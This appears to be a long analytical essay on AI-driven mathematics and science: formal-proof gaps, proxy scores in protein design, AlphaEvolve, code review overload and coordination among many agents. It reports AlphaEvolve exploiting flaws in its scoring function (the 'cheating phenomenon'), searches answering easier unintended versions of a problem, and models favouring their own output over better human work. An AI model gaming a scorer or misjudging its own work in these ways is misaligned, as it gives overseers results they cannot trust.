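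The assumptions of a machine-checked proof sometimes include its conclusion. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) lists twenty entries that are narrower than the corresponding textbook claims. In eleven of them, a definition already contains the conclusion, so the proof only extracts it.

Such mistakes are more likely to matter in a large search, because it tends to find whichever version of a question is easiest to prove. In Google DeepMind's Erdős project, most of the technically correct responses answered an unintended version of the problem. If those responses had come with formal proofs of what they stated, a flawless proof checker would have accepted them all.

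Formal code may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Xena counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted OpenAI's proof that one exotic four-dimensional sphere exists. That is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the accompanying papers also assert that there are infinitely many such spheres.

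### Short statements that few people can judge

Lean can check proofs, so people only have to read the formal statements and check that they match the intended theorems, which takes much less reading. Kallel and El Louadi found that the Lean files for OpenAI's ten August results contained 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, about 0.26% as much.

But those statements use 218 definitions that aren't in Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose contents experts have reviewed. The result on the closest vector problem, which is important for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, uses 40 of them, including its own definition of NP. If a definition is subtly wrong, Lean will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Readers therefore need to know both the subject and Lean to check the definitions, and few people know both.

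Kallel and El Louadi argue that proof checkers have removed a safeguard. A referee who reads a proof line by line has to understand what it is about, and may notice that the theorem isn't the one people wanted. If Lean checks the proof instead, nobody gets that chance. OpenAI's files recorded the August formalizations as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed them, though a person may also have read the statements.

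One of the ten results led to a long dispute. Connes's rigidity conjecture holds that, for certain infinite groups, an algebra built from the group determines which group it came from. OpenAI's model constructed a counterexample. Within a day, a critic objected that the groups in the counterexample lacked a required property, namely that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent error in it. They also noted that the critique looked machine-written and that the institution behind it seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right.

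Kallel and El Louadi take this as evidence that formal proofs can't settle disputes about meaning, but their example supports a narrower point. The formal statement includes the disputed property, and they agree that its definition is standard. Lean had therefore already confirmed that the groups have the property, and the objection could succeed only if the kernel had a bug. Lean couldn't confirm that other definitions, such as that of the algebra, matched what Connes meant.

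The statement is only 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that a qualified person could read it in an afternoon but could take days to certify it. After four weeks, they knew of no specialist who had publicly certified it.

They contrast this with OpenAI's disproof of another Erdős conjecture in May 2026. Five mathematicians published a simplified version of that disproof on the same day, and they had checked it themselves. Two cases from one company can't show how often such disputes will happen, but they suggest that the supply of willing experts can matter more than the amount of text.

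Some statements require far more reading to check. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof took up thousands of pages. Xena reports that the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions and that nobody seems to have carefully checked them all. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem gives a complete list of these groups, so a wrong definition would probably cause the list to omit a real group, making the theorem false.

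### The Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory

The Riemann hypothesis is at the easy end of this range. It is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a particular line. The formal statement of OpenAI's October result about the same function is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Leech and colleagues conclude that there is "little room for rigging", and note that someone else has already repeated the check.

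In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. A formal version can use the same definition, so people need very little time to check that it means the right thing. They still have to read the argument to learn why the hypothesis is true and what else the method can prove.

Quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, leaves more for people to judge. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the theory exists in four dimensions. Physicists had already used the theory for decades, but "exists" here means that there is a mathematical object with a precise list of properties. Experts have to decide whether the formal version lists the right properties and whether the proof properly credits earlier work, because Lean can't check either. Douglas, Gross and colleagues report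 in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but objected that it didn't properly credit the earlier human work it rests on.

### Is understanding now scarce?

If AI can find proofs and Lean can check them, understanding may become scarcer than theorems. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies' race to solve famous problems harms the field. They accepted that AI can solve such problems, but objected that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

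*The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) describes one of the mathematician Bessis's best theorems, which was easy to state and prove once the right definitions existed. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it simple. One of those definitions later helped Bessis solve a well-known problem, and other people developed the ideas in a 700-page book. A search that rewards only finished proofs gives no credit for such a definition, even though it can make many later proofs easier.

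Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, emphasizes choosing what to work on. Mathematicians used to be able to judge a result partly by how hard it was to prove. If machines can prove hard theorems on demand, difficulty is no longer a good sign of importance, and people have to decide more deliberately which questions deserve attention. Braverman thinks AI can help them explore but can't decide what matters to them.

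Better AI wouldn't refute this claim, because the claim is about whose values count. But it doesn't show that AI-driven mathematics would slow down without human understanding. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 sets of results, they could do many new things with them. Aaronson takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy for AI to do the understanding and applying as well.

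Taylor writes that mathematicians can now use AI to verify their own papers in Lean, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. The same models can explain a step that a reader doesn't follow or rewrite an argument for a different audience. This should make the mathematics easier to understand, though a person still has to take the time to learn it.

Before AI could do such work, a team led by the mathematician Johan Commelin used Lean to verify a difficult proof by the Fields medalist Peter Scholze. According to a Lean (2026) presentation, the team simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Human or AI searchers may therefore be able to improve on results that they only partly understand.

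Whether AI can also audit statements is more controversial. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can do so, even in principle. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question, you would need a formal version of the question, which would also need checking. They conclude that the chain of checks must end with a person's judgment.

The argument shows that a proof checker can't determine whether a formal statement matches the informal question. It doesn't follow that a human must make that judgment, since an AI model can also read the two and compare them. The model might judge badly, but people can measure its accuracy.

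The evidence so far is mixed. *M2F (2026)* describes a system that translates textbooks into Lean. For every theorem the system was later asked to prove, people compared the translation with the original text, and they found nothing to correct. But *Formalizing Numerical Analysis (2026)* found AI-written statements that covered only part of a textbook definition or added assumptions the book didn't make. M2F's developers use AI reviewers to decide what people should look at first but don't rely on them for approval, because the reviewers may share the translator's blind spots.

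Part of an audit can become ordinary proof checking. If a statement uses a new definition of a concept that Mathlib already contains, an AI system can prove the two definitions equivalent, and Lean can check the proof. If Mathlib lacks the concept, the system can prove well-known facts about the new definition, which a wrong definition would probably fail to satisfy. People would then have fewer definitions to read, but they would still have to judge whether those facts were a good enough test.

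Shared definitions also have to be good enough for others to build on. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. If thousands of agents each write their own definition of the same object, every proof may be correct, but an agent must prove that two definitions describe the same object before it can combine proofs that use them.

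## Laboratory science and software, where checking takes time

No proof checker can confirm that a drug works or that a program does what its users need. Outside mathematics, a search usually checks candidates in two stages. A quick proxy, such as a simulation, a set of unit tests or an AI judge, scores all of them. The few that score best then go through a slow, expensive test, such as a laboratory experiment or a careful review by an engineer, to determine whether they work.

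### How the proxy's errors limit the slow test

Suppose AI agents design 10,000 molecules, 1% of which work, and a laboratory can test 30. The table shows how many working molecules the laboratory finds on average if it picks the 30 at random from those the proxy accepts.

| Working molecules the proxy accepts | Useless molecules the proxy accepts | Total accepted | Share that work | Found in 30 tests |
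|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proxy | No proxy | 10,000 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 80% | 20% | 2,060 | 4% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 2% | 278 | 29% | 8.6 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 100 | 80% | 24 |
| 40% | 2% | 238 | 17% | 5 |

If the laboratory's test is accurate, the proxy's false acceptances use up tests but don't lead to wrong answers. If a share q of the accepted molecules work, each success takes an average of 1/q tests, which is 100 without a proxy and about 3.5 with the proxy in the third row.

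False rejections are harder to notice than false acceptances. A laboratory that tests only the molecules the proxy accepts never learns which of the others would have worked. To find out, it has to use some of its tests on rejected molecules.

Designing more molecules helps only if the proxy ranks them instead of just passing or failing them. Even then, the top-ranked molecules may be ones that the proxy scores too high.

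### AlphaEvolve, where the score is enough

Some problems need no slow test, because a computer can measure the thing people want. Google's AlphaEvolve, the system that packed hexagons, works on problems of this kind. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve can't modify. The system then repeats a loop:

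1. It picks some of the better-scoring programs found so far.
2. A language model rewrites them, using the user's advice.
3. The scoring function runs each new program and gives it a number.
4. The programs with the highest scores become the starting points for the next round.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why AlphaEvolve changes programs instead of solutions directly. Suppose you want to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. An ordinary search adds or removes one line at a time, and each change is almost instant. A call to a language model is far slower, so AlphaEvolve usually asks the model for a program that does the searching. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, so one call to the model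 can lead to millions of quick checks.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) says the system needs problems whose solutions can be written as algorithms and checked by a computer. Such problems also exist outside pure mathematics. For example, the company says a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing resources worldwide.

In practice, the score also has to reward partial progress, which is the last of Wei's five properties of verifiable tasks. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues looked for the largest number of cylinders that can all touch each other. Scoring by the distances between cylinders, rather than by how many touched, gave credit for moving two of them closer together and made the search faster and more successful.

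Finally, the score must not have loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. For instance, if a function must never be negative but the scoring program checks it only at selected points, the search may find a function that dips below zero between them. A score also covers only the cases included in it. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve on a geometry problem with a finite list of test cases, and warns that the result cannot be interpreted apart from that list.

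Turning good scores into a general theorem may still require a slow check. Georgiev and colleagues searched grids whose side length is a prime number for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They scored the sets for many particular primes but wanted a construction that works for infinitely many. In three dimensions, another Google system proved a formula for the size of one such set, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

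AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution to most of the 67 problems in that project and improved on several. Georgiev and colleagues think it is best at finding the right combination of standard ideas, and probably the wrong tool for a problem that needs a deep new idea. They usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, and the system could then try thousands of programs without further human checking.

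### Designing proteins in two days

In biology, a computer can predict whether a design will work, but only an experiment can confirm it. In August 2026, Anthropic published results from a campaign in which its Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by binding to a target and blocking it.

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, received the names of 16 targets, a reading list and about 16,000 words of instructions on how to run a campaign. People made none of the design decisions. The models chose the binding site on each target, installed open-source design software, generated candidates and improved the promising ones. For each target, a campaign had to deliver 30 designs, ranked from most to least promising.

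The proxy was a set of programs that predict the shape of the design and the target together and report a confidence level for the prediction. Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they bound. Neither laboratory knew which model had produced a design or how the design had ranked. One target clumped during testing and gave no usable results, which left 1,320 designs for 15 targets.

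| Campaign | Targets | Designs | Binders | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 13 | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 13 | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, a 24-hour session for each target | 15 | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, a 24-hour session for each target | 2 | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |
| Total | 15 | 1,320 | 354 | 26.8% |

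Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares hit rates of 22% to 35% with the 10% to 15% typical today. The higher range excludes the two small campaigns in the fourth row. The comparison is loose because the typical rate comes from a public database of designs for other sets of targets, and success varies greatly between targets. The Claude models succeeded with 72 of 90 designs for a protein called TREM2 but with none of 90 for another called MBP.

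Comparisons on the same target are more informative. Adaptyv Bio had held open design competitions for six of the targets. Shanehsazzadeh reports that Claude's hit rate was higher on four of them. On RBX1, for example, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. The difference on the other two targets could easily be due to chance. The reading list contained results from four of the competitions, including the one for RBX1, so the models had information that the original entrants lacked.

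Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time, but those sessions also had 2.8 times as much computing budget per target, so the result doesn't show that focus helps.

### How well the cheap score worked

Higher-ranked designs bound more often. Across the three larger campaigns, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 44% of the top five, 39% of the top ten and 28% of all 30. If the laboratories had tested only the top design from each list, they would have made 41 proteins instead of 1,230 and still found a binder for 12 of the 14 targets that yielded any.

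But the score did little to predict whether a whole target would fail. Designs for the three least successful targets had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, while those for two much more successful targets had a median of 0.72. For MBP, all 90 designs failed, which would almost never happen if each had an independent 27% chance of binding. The designs shared some weakness that the score didn't detect, so testing more designs of the same kind in the laboratory might have produced only more failures.

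The laboratory tests weren't perfect either. The two laboratories measured 1,235 of the designs in different ways, and their initial results agreed for 89%, so using only one laboratory would have mislabeled some designs. Shanehsazzadeh combined the two sets of measurements under a fixed rule.

### What better designs saved

The campaign saved labor and laboratory tests. Experts often need days or weeks to run the design software for a single target, while the models handled up to 14 targets in two days. A laboratory has to test eight designs for each binder it finds at a hit rate of 12.5%, but only about three at 35%.

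Anthropic says that laboratory validation "still takes weeks." A laboratory can test hundreds of proteins at once, so a higher hit rate reduces the number of tests more than it shortens the wait for results.

This wait matters when each round of design depends on the results of the last. Suppose design takes four weeks and testing takes three, so a team completes about seven rounds a year. If AI cuts the design time to two days, the team completes about 16. Even instant design would allow only about 17, because each round would still need three weeks of testing. Further gains would have to come from faster tests or from needing fewer rounds.

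The campaign had one round. Adaptyv describes the next step as a loop in which an agent receives the measurements, learns from the failures and designs another batch. The company sells such tests, so it has an interest in promoting this loop, but the campaign's data suggest that a second round could help. An agent would begin it knowing that its approach to MBP had failed, which it couldn't have learned from the scores.

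Some of the time that laboratory tests take has nothing to do with biology or chemistry. Anthropic gave a Claude model the raw data from a contract laboratory's routine check of a chemical. The model returned an analysis in under 25 minutes that matched the laboratory's on the main measurements. The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement. The instruments need only minutes, and the laboratory recorded about two minutes of hands-on processing for one of the two analyses, so most of the four days was apparently waiting, which AI can reduce. But this was only one sample, and AI can't shorten an experiment whose length depends on how fast cells grow or a disease develops.

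Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug. Shanehsazzadeh's team didn't test whether any of the 354 binders has a useful effect. Adaptyv lists the remaining steps: showing that a protein is stable and can be manufactured, has the intended effect in cells, works in more realistic tissue models, and is safe and effective in patients. Each step is harder than the last. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) points out that the standard of success may be clear in such cases, but testing a biological hypothesis can take months and testing a drug can take years.

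### An enzyme system with no known function

A month after the protein results, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. If all the agents ran the whole time, they worked about 20,000 hours in total, roughly what one person works in ten years.

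The search took less than a day, but as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Similarity to a known system is quick to check, but it is only a proxy for a useful function. Biologists have to do experiments to find the actual function, and more agents searching the same databases wouldn't replace those experiments.

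It was also hard to establish whether the find was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude doesn't train on user transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. An agent can search the published literature for earlier discoveries in minutes, but it won't find other laboratories' unpublished results there.

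### Code review when AI writes the code

Automated tests are a quick way to check software, but they miss bugs and can't show whether a change is a good idea. So most teams also have a second engineer review each pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) before merging it. AI agents can now produce pull requests much faster than engineers can read them.

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

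| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| All pull requests | 1× | 3.1× |
| People reviewing them | 1× | 1.5× |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer received about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers responded mostly by approving more of them without comment. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three a month both before and after, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests with written comments grew by a factor of about 1.7, close to the growth in the number of reviewers, as you would expect if each person has time for only a few careful reviews.

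The average time to review a developer's changes also rose by roughly 12% after that developer started using AI. But review didn't limit the company's output the way laboratory work limits biology, because a reviewer can approve a change without reading it closely. Too little capacity for checking can therefore lead to weaker checks instead of a longer queue.

Anthropic reports the same shortage internally. Its *When AI builds itself* says that as AI produced more code, "human code review has become a new bottleneck." A few months earlier, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) had said that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read carefully. Anthropic was launching an automated reviewer at the time, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted fit this description.

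According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests in open-source projects that received no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the share for people's pull requests. Agents' pull requests also merged faster than people's in every month of the study.

A change that merges quickly may still be hard to review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merges, but pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than those from people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from AI. Agents' pull requests may merge faster partly because people give agents smaller and better-defined tasks.

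### Whether more defects get through

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These measures are coarse and miss defects nobody has noticed yet. The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality, because reviewers who approve changes without reading them closely will merge bad ones too.

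A direct comparison with human code is less reassuring. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) tracked how often merged pull requests in popular open-source projects introduced a problem that a later change fixed. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' pull requests had needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The data end in mid-2025, so they describe much weaker agents than today's.

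The same agent that wrote the original change submitted about 70% of the fixes, and people submitted 27%. Fixing a known bug may therefore take little human time, but someone or something has to notice the bug first. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that information available at merging, such as a change's size, barely distinguished the changes that later needed a fix. The exception was the number of commits (saved steps) in a pull request. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a later fix, so reviewers with little time could start with the pull requests that have the most commits.

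Other problems build up slowly. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. The projects produced significantly more code only in the first two months, but their code stayed more complex for longer. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that study's lasting increases as 41% in code complexity and 30% in warnings from automatic code checkers.

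*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found a similar pattern with coding agents. Projects that had never used AI tools made 36% more commits after adopting agents, while projects that already used AI tools gained almost nothing. Code complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. Complex code is harder to follow, so it probably slows later reviews.

### Hypotheses waiting for tests

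Scientists report a similar imbalance. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

A backlog grows whenever new hypotheses arrive faster than scientists can test them, even if testing is also speeding up. The survey therefore doesn't show research has slowed. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The figures are the scientists' own estimates. A longer list of hypotheses is a loss only if some of the untested ones are better than those scientists test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated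 ideas the biggest question research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

One response is to have AI judge which hypotheses deserve a test. This requires research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing before the results are in. Cao and Yang argue that the most original ideas are the hardest to judge in advance, because a new concept's value may only become clear in later work that uses it. A score based on today's problems can't measure that later value.

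In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested how well six recent models handle open-ended research by giving them tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

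Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the real tasks, which were graded by hand.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A laboratory that used them to choose experiments could end up testing the models' ideas while better human ones stayed in the backlog.

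## Sharing results among many searchers

When one of a thousand agents confirms a result, the other 999 gain nothing until they learn of it. They also have to trust it, or each will repeat the check. And they need it in a form they can use, because a program that runs only on its author's machine may have to be rewritten.

Angere and Olsson (2016) observe that if several groups each take one part of a question, they have to pool their findings to answer the whole. When everyone works on the same simple question, it is less obvious how much they should tell each other.

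### Duplicated work

Suppose that 1,000 agents each pick one of 1,000 equally promising directions at random, without telling the others. The chance that all of them miss a particular direction is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The average number of directions that at least one agent tries is therefore

1,000 × (1 − 0.999^1,000) ≈ 632

If the agents signed up for directions on a shared list, they would cover all 1,000. Without the list, even 2,000 agents would cover only about 865.

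This overlap wastes the most effort when a single attempt is enough to settle whether a direction works. Suppose only one direction leads to the solution. If an agent that tries it always succeeds, the list raises the chance of success from 63% to 100%. If an agent that tries it succeeds only one time in ten, the list raises the chance from 9.5% to 10%, because a second attempt in the right direction adds nearly as much to the chance of success as the first.

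Copies of one model may make the same choices more often than if each chose at random. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name. In another test, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

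If 600 of the 1,000 agents in the example favored the same direction and the other 400 chose at random, they would try only about 330 directions between them.

### Can scientists share too much?

In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that a scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results. The argument rests on a simulation that works roughly as follows. Doctors choose between an old treatment that succeeds 50% of the time and a new one that, unknown to them, succeeds 50.1% of the time. Each doctor starts with a different guess about the new treatment, uses whichever treatment seems better, and learns from her own results and those of her contacts.

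The doctors learn about the new treatment only while someone is using it. If an unlucky run of early results persuades everyone to drop it, no later evidence can correct the mistake. Ten doctors who all see each other's results settle on the better treatment about 89% of the time, compared with about 97% when they form a ring and each sees only two neighbors' results. Unlucky results spread more slowly around the ring, so someone is more likely to be still testing the new treatment when better results arrive. But doctors in a ring take longer to agree, and Zollman found this tradeoff between reliability and speed to be robust.

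Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the settings and found that the benefit of less communication often disappeared. The benefit appears mainly when the problem is very hard to learn about, with few researchers, small samples and two nearly equal treatments. Otherwise, a fully connected community is about as reliable and reaches an answer sooner. In a 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation", though the abstract of the published version leaves this out.

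Thousands of AI agents would form a large community with plenty of data, so a run of bad luck is unlikely to mislead them all. But the doctors in the simulation start with different guesses, and copies of one model might not. If a thousand copies all started with the same low opinion of the new treatment, none would ever try it. Cutting or adding connections between them wouldn't help, but giving some of them different instructions might.

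Zollman's doctors have only two options, but in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated a search over a huge number of possible solutions. The parts of each solution interact, so improving one can make another worse. In each round, an agent copied its best neighbor if that neighbor had a better solution, and otherwise tried a small change to its own. Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but soon everyone had the same fairly good solution, which no small change could improve. Poorly connected groups kept different solutions alive for longer and did better in the end.

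Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best spot on a hidden landscape. The well-connected groups did better, even though this kind of landscape was expected to favor slower communication.

A compromise is to share results only at intervals. In *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three people to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Groups that saw each other's routes only some of the time found the best route about as often as people working alone, and their average route was about as good as that of groups in constant contact. This would be easy to try with AI agents, which can work alone for an hour and then read what the others have posted.

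Zollman (2025) concludes in an overview of the field that whether more connections are good depends on the problem and the community.

### Polymath and the Equational Theories Project

In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns unavoidable patterns in a many-dimensional version of tic-tac-toe. He asked them to post small, unfinished ideas instead of working them out alone first. According to Michael Nielsen's *Reinventing Discovery* (2011), 27 people essentially solved the problem in 37 days, writing about 800 mathematical comments.

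Later Polymath projects, as these collaborations became known, had mixed success. One of the best known began in 2013, after Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Participants cut this bound to 4,680 and then, using a new method from James Maynard, to 246. The problem suited a crowd because different people could improve different parts of the argument, and they could measure each improvement by how much it lowered the bound. Another project failed to solve the Erdős discrepancy problem, but its participants had shared their partial results, and Terence Tao used one of them to solve the problem in 2015.

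Polymath participants had to read each other's arguments to check them, and anyone who joined late had hundreds of comments to catch up on. The Equational Theories Project, which Tao started in September 2024, avoided most of this work by using Lean. Its aim was to determine which of 4,694 simple laws imply which others. Each is a law that an operation on two objects might obey, such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x. Averaging two numbers obeys this law because the order doesn't matter. But if you average two of three numbers and then average the result with the third, the answer depends on which two you started with. So x ∘ y = y ∘ x doesn't imply the associative law, (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z).

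Contributors answered all 22,028,942 such questions and formalized the answers in Lean within about seven months, using both human arguments and automated theorem provers. Lean checked every contribution, so the organizers could accept one from a stranger or a machine without knowing whether its source was reliable. Contributors could also build on each other's results immediately. If one person proved that law A implies law B and another proved that B implies C, nobody had to work on whether A implies C.

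Few research problems divide this neatly into separate questions. All 22 million questions had the same form, so the organizers could write the formal statements in advance, and nobody had to judge whether a contributor had proved the right thing. Contributors could also use each other's proofs without understanding them.

### More papers than readers

Most science has no such checker, and researchers have to choose what to read. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and found that when a field publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate on already famous papers, and new papers seldom become famous. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000.

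Chu and Evans suggest that readers facing too many papers rely on the ones everyone already knows, and that a new idea can't build an audience when so many others compete for attention. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because large fields differ from small ones in other ways. Some may be older and have fewer important discoveries left.

AI is adding to the number of papers. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It said in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope." It called the limit a stopgap. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite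 author cap* (2026), though they might have risen further without the limit.

The limit protects moderators' time, but it caps how many papers each person can post regardless of their quality. At two a month, a single submitter would need 30 years to post the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in one day.

AI agents can read far more than people, so the problem may be less severe for them. But if every agent ranks papers the same way, they will all read the same few and overlook the same good ideas.

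### Building on near misses

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where anyone's AI agents can work on open mathematical problems. Each problem has a public scoring program, a leaderboard from which agents can download the best solutions, and a discussion forum. Between the launch on March 19, 2026 and May, agents beat the best known results on 11 of 15 problems. Some improvements were tiny, such as lowering a bound from 0.380876 to 0.380871.

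The most impressive result is on the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central one without overlapping. It is 6 for circles on a flat surface and 12 for balls in ordinary space, but nobody knows it in 11 dimensions. The best known arrangement there had 582 balls for about 40 years, until people found one with 592 and AlphaEvolve then found one with 593.

The agents on EinsteinArena tried to fit 594 balls without overlap, and the scoring program measured how much the balls overlapped. For a long time, several agents made small improvements to one arrangement whose score was stuck near 0.156. Then an agent submitted a different arrangement that scored 0.0119, and others switched to improving that one. An agent called KawaiiCorgi found a better way to shrink the overlaps and reduced its measure of error to about 10^−50. It noticed that many of the numbers describing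 the arrangement were close to whole numbers, and rounding them produced an arrangement with no overlap.

Every submission before the last was wrong because some of the balls overlapped. A pass/fail verifier would have rejected them all, but agents could use the score to see which failures were worth building on. After the agents reached 594, Bianchi and colleagues had agents extend the method to get 604, a record that *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) also cites.

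The project had no comparison group of isolated agents with the same computing budget, so it doesn't show how much the sharing helped. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* reports new records in 19 dimensions from one autonomous investigation that didn't rely on an open forum.

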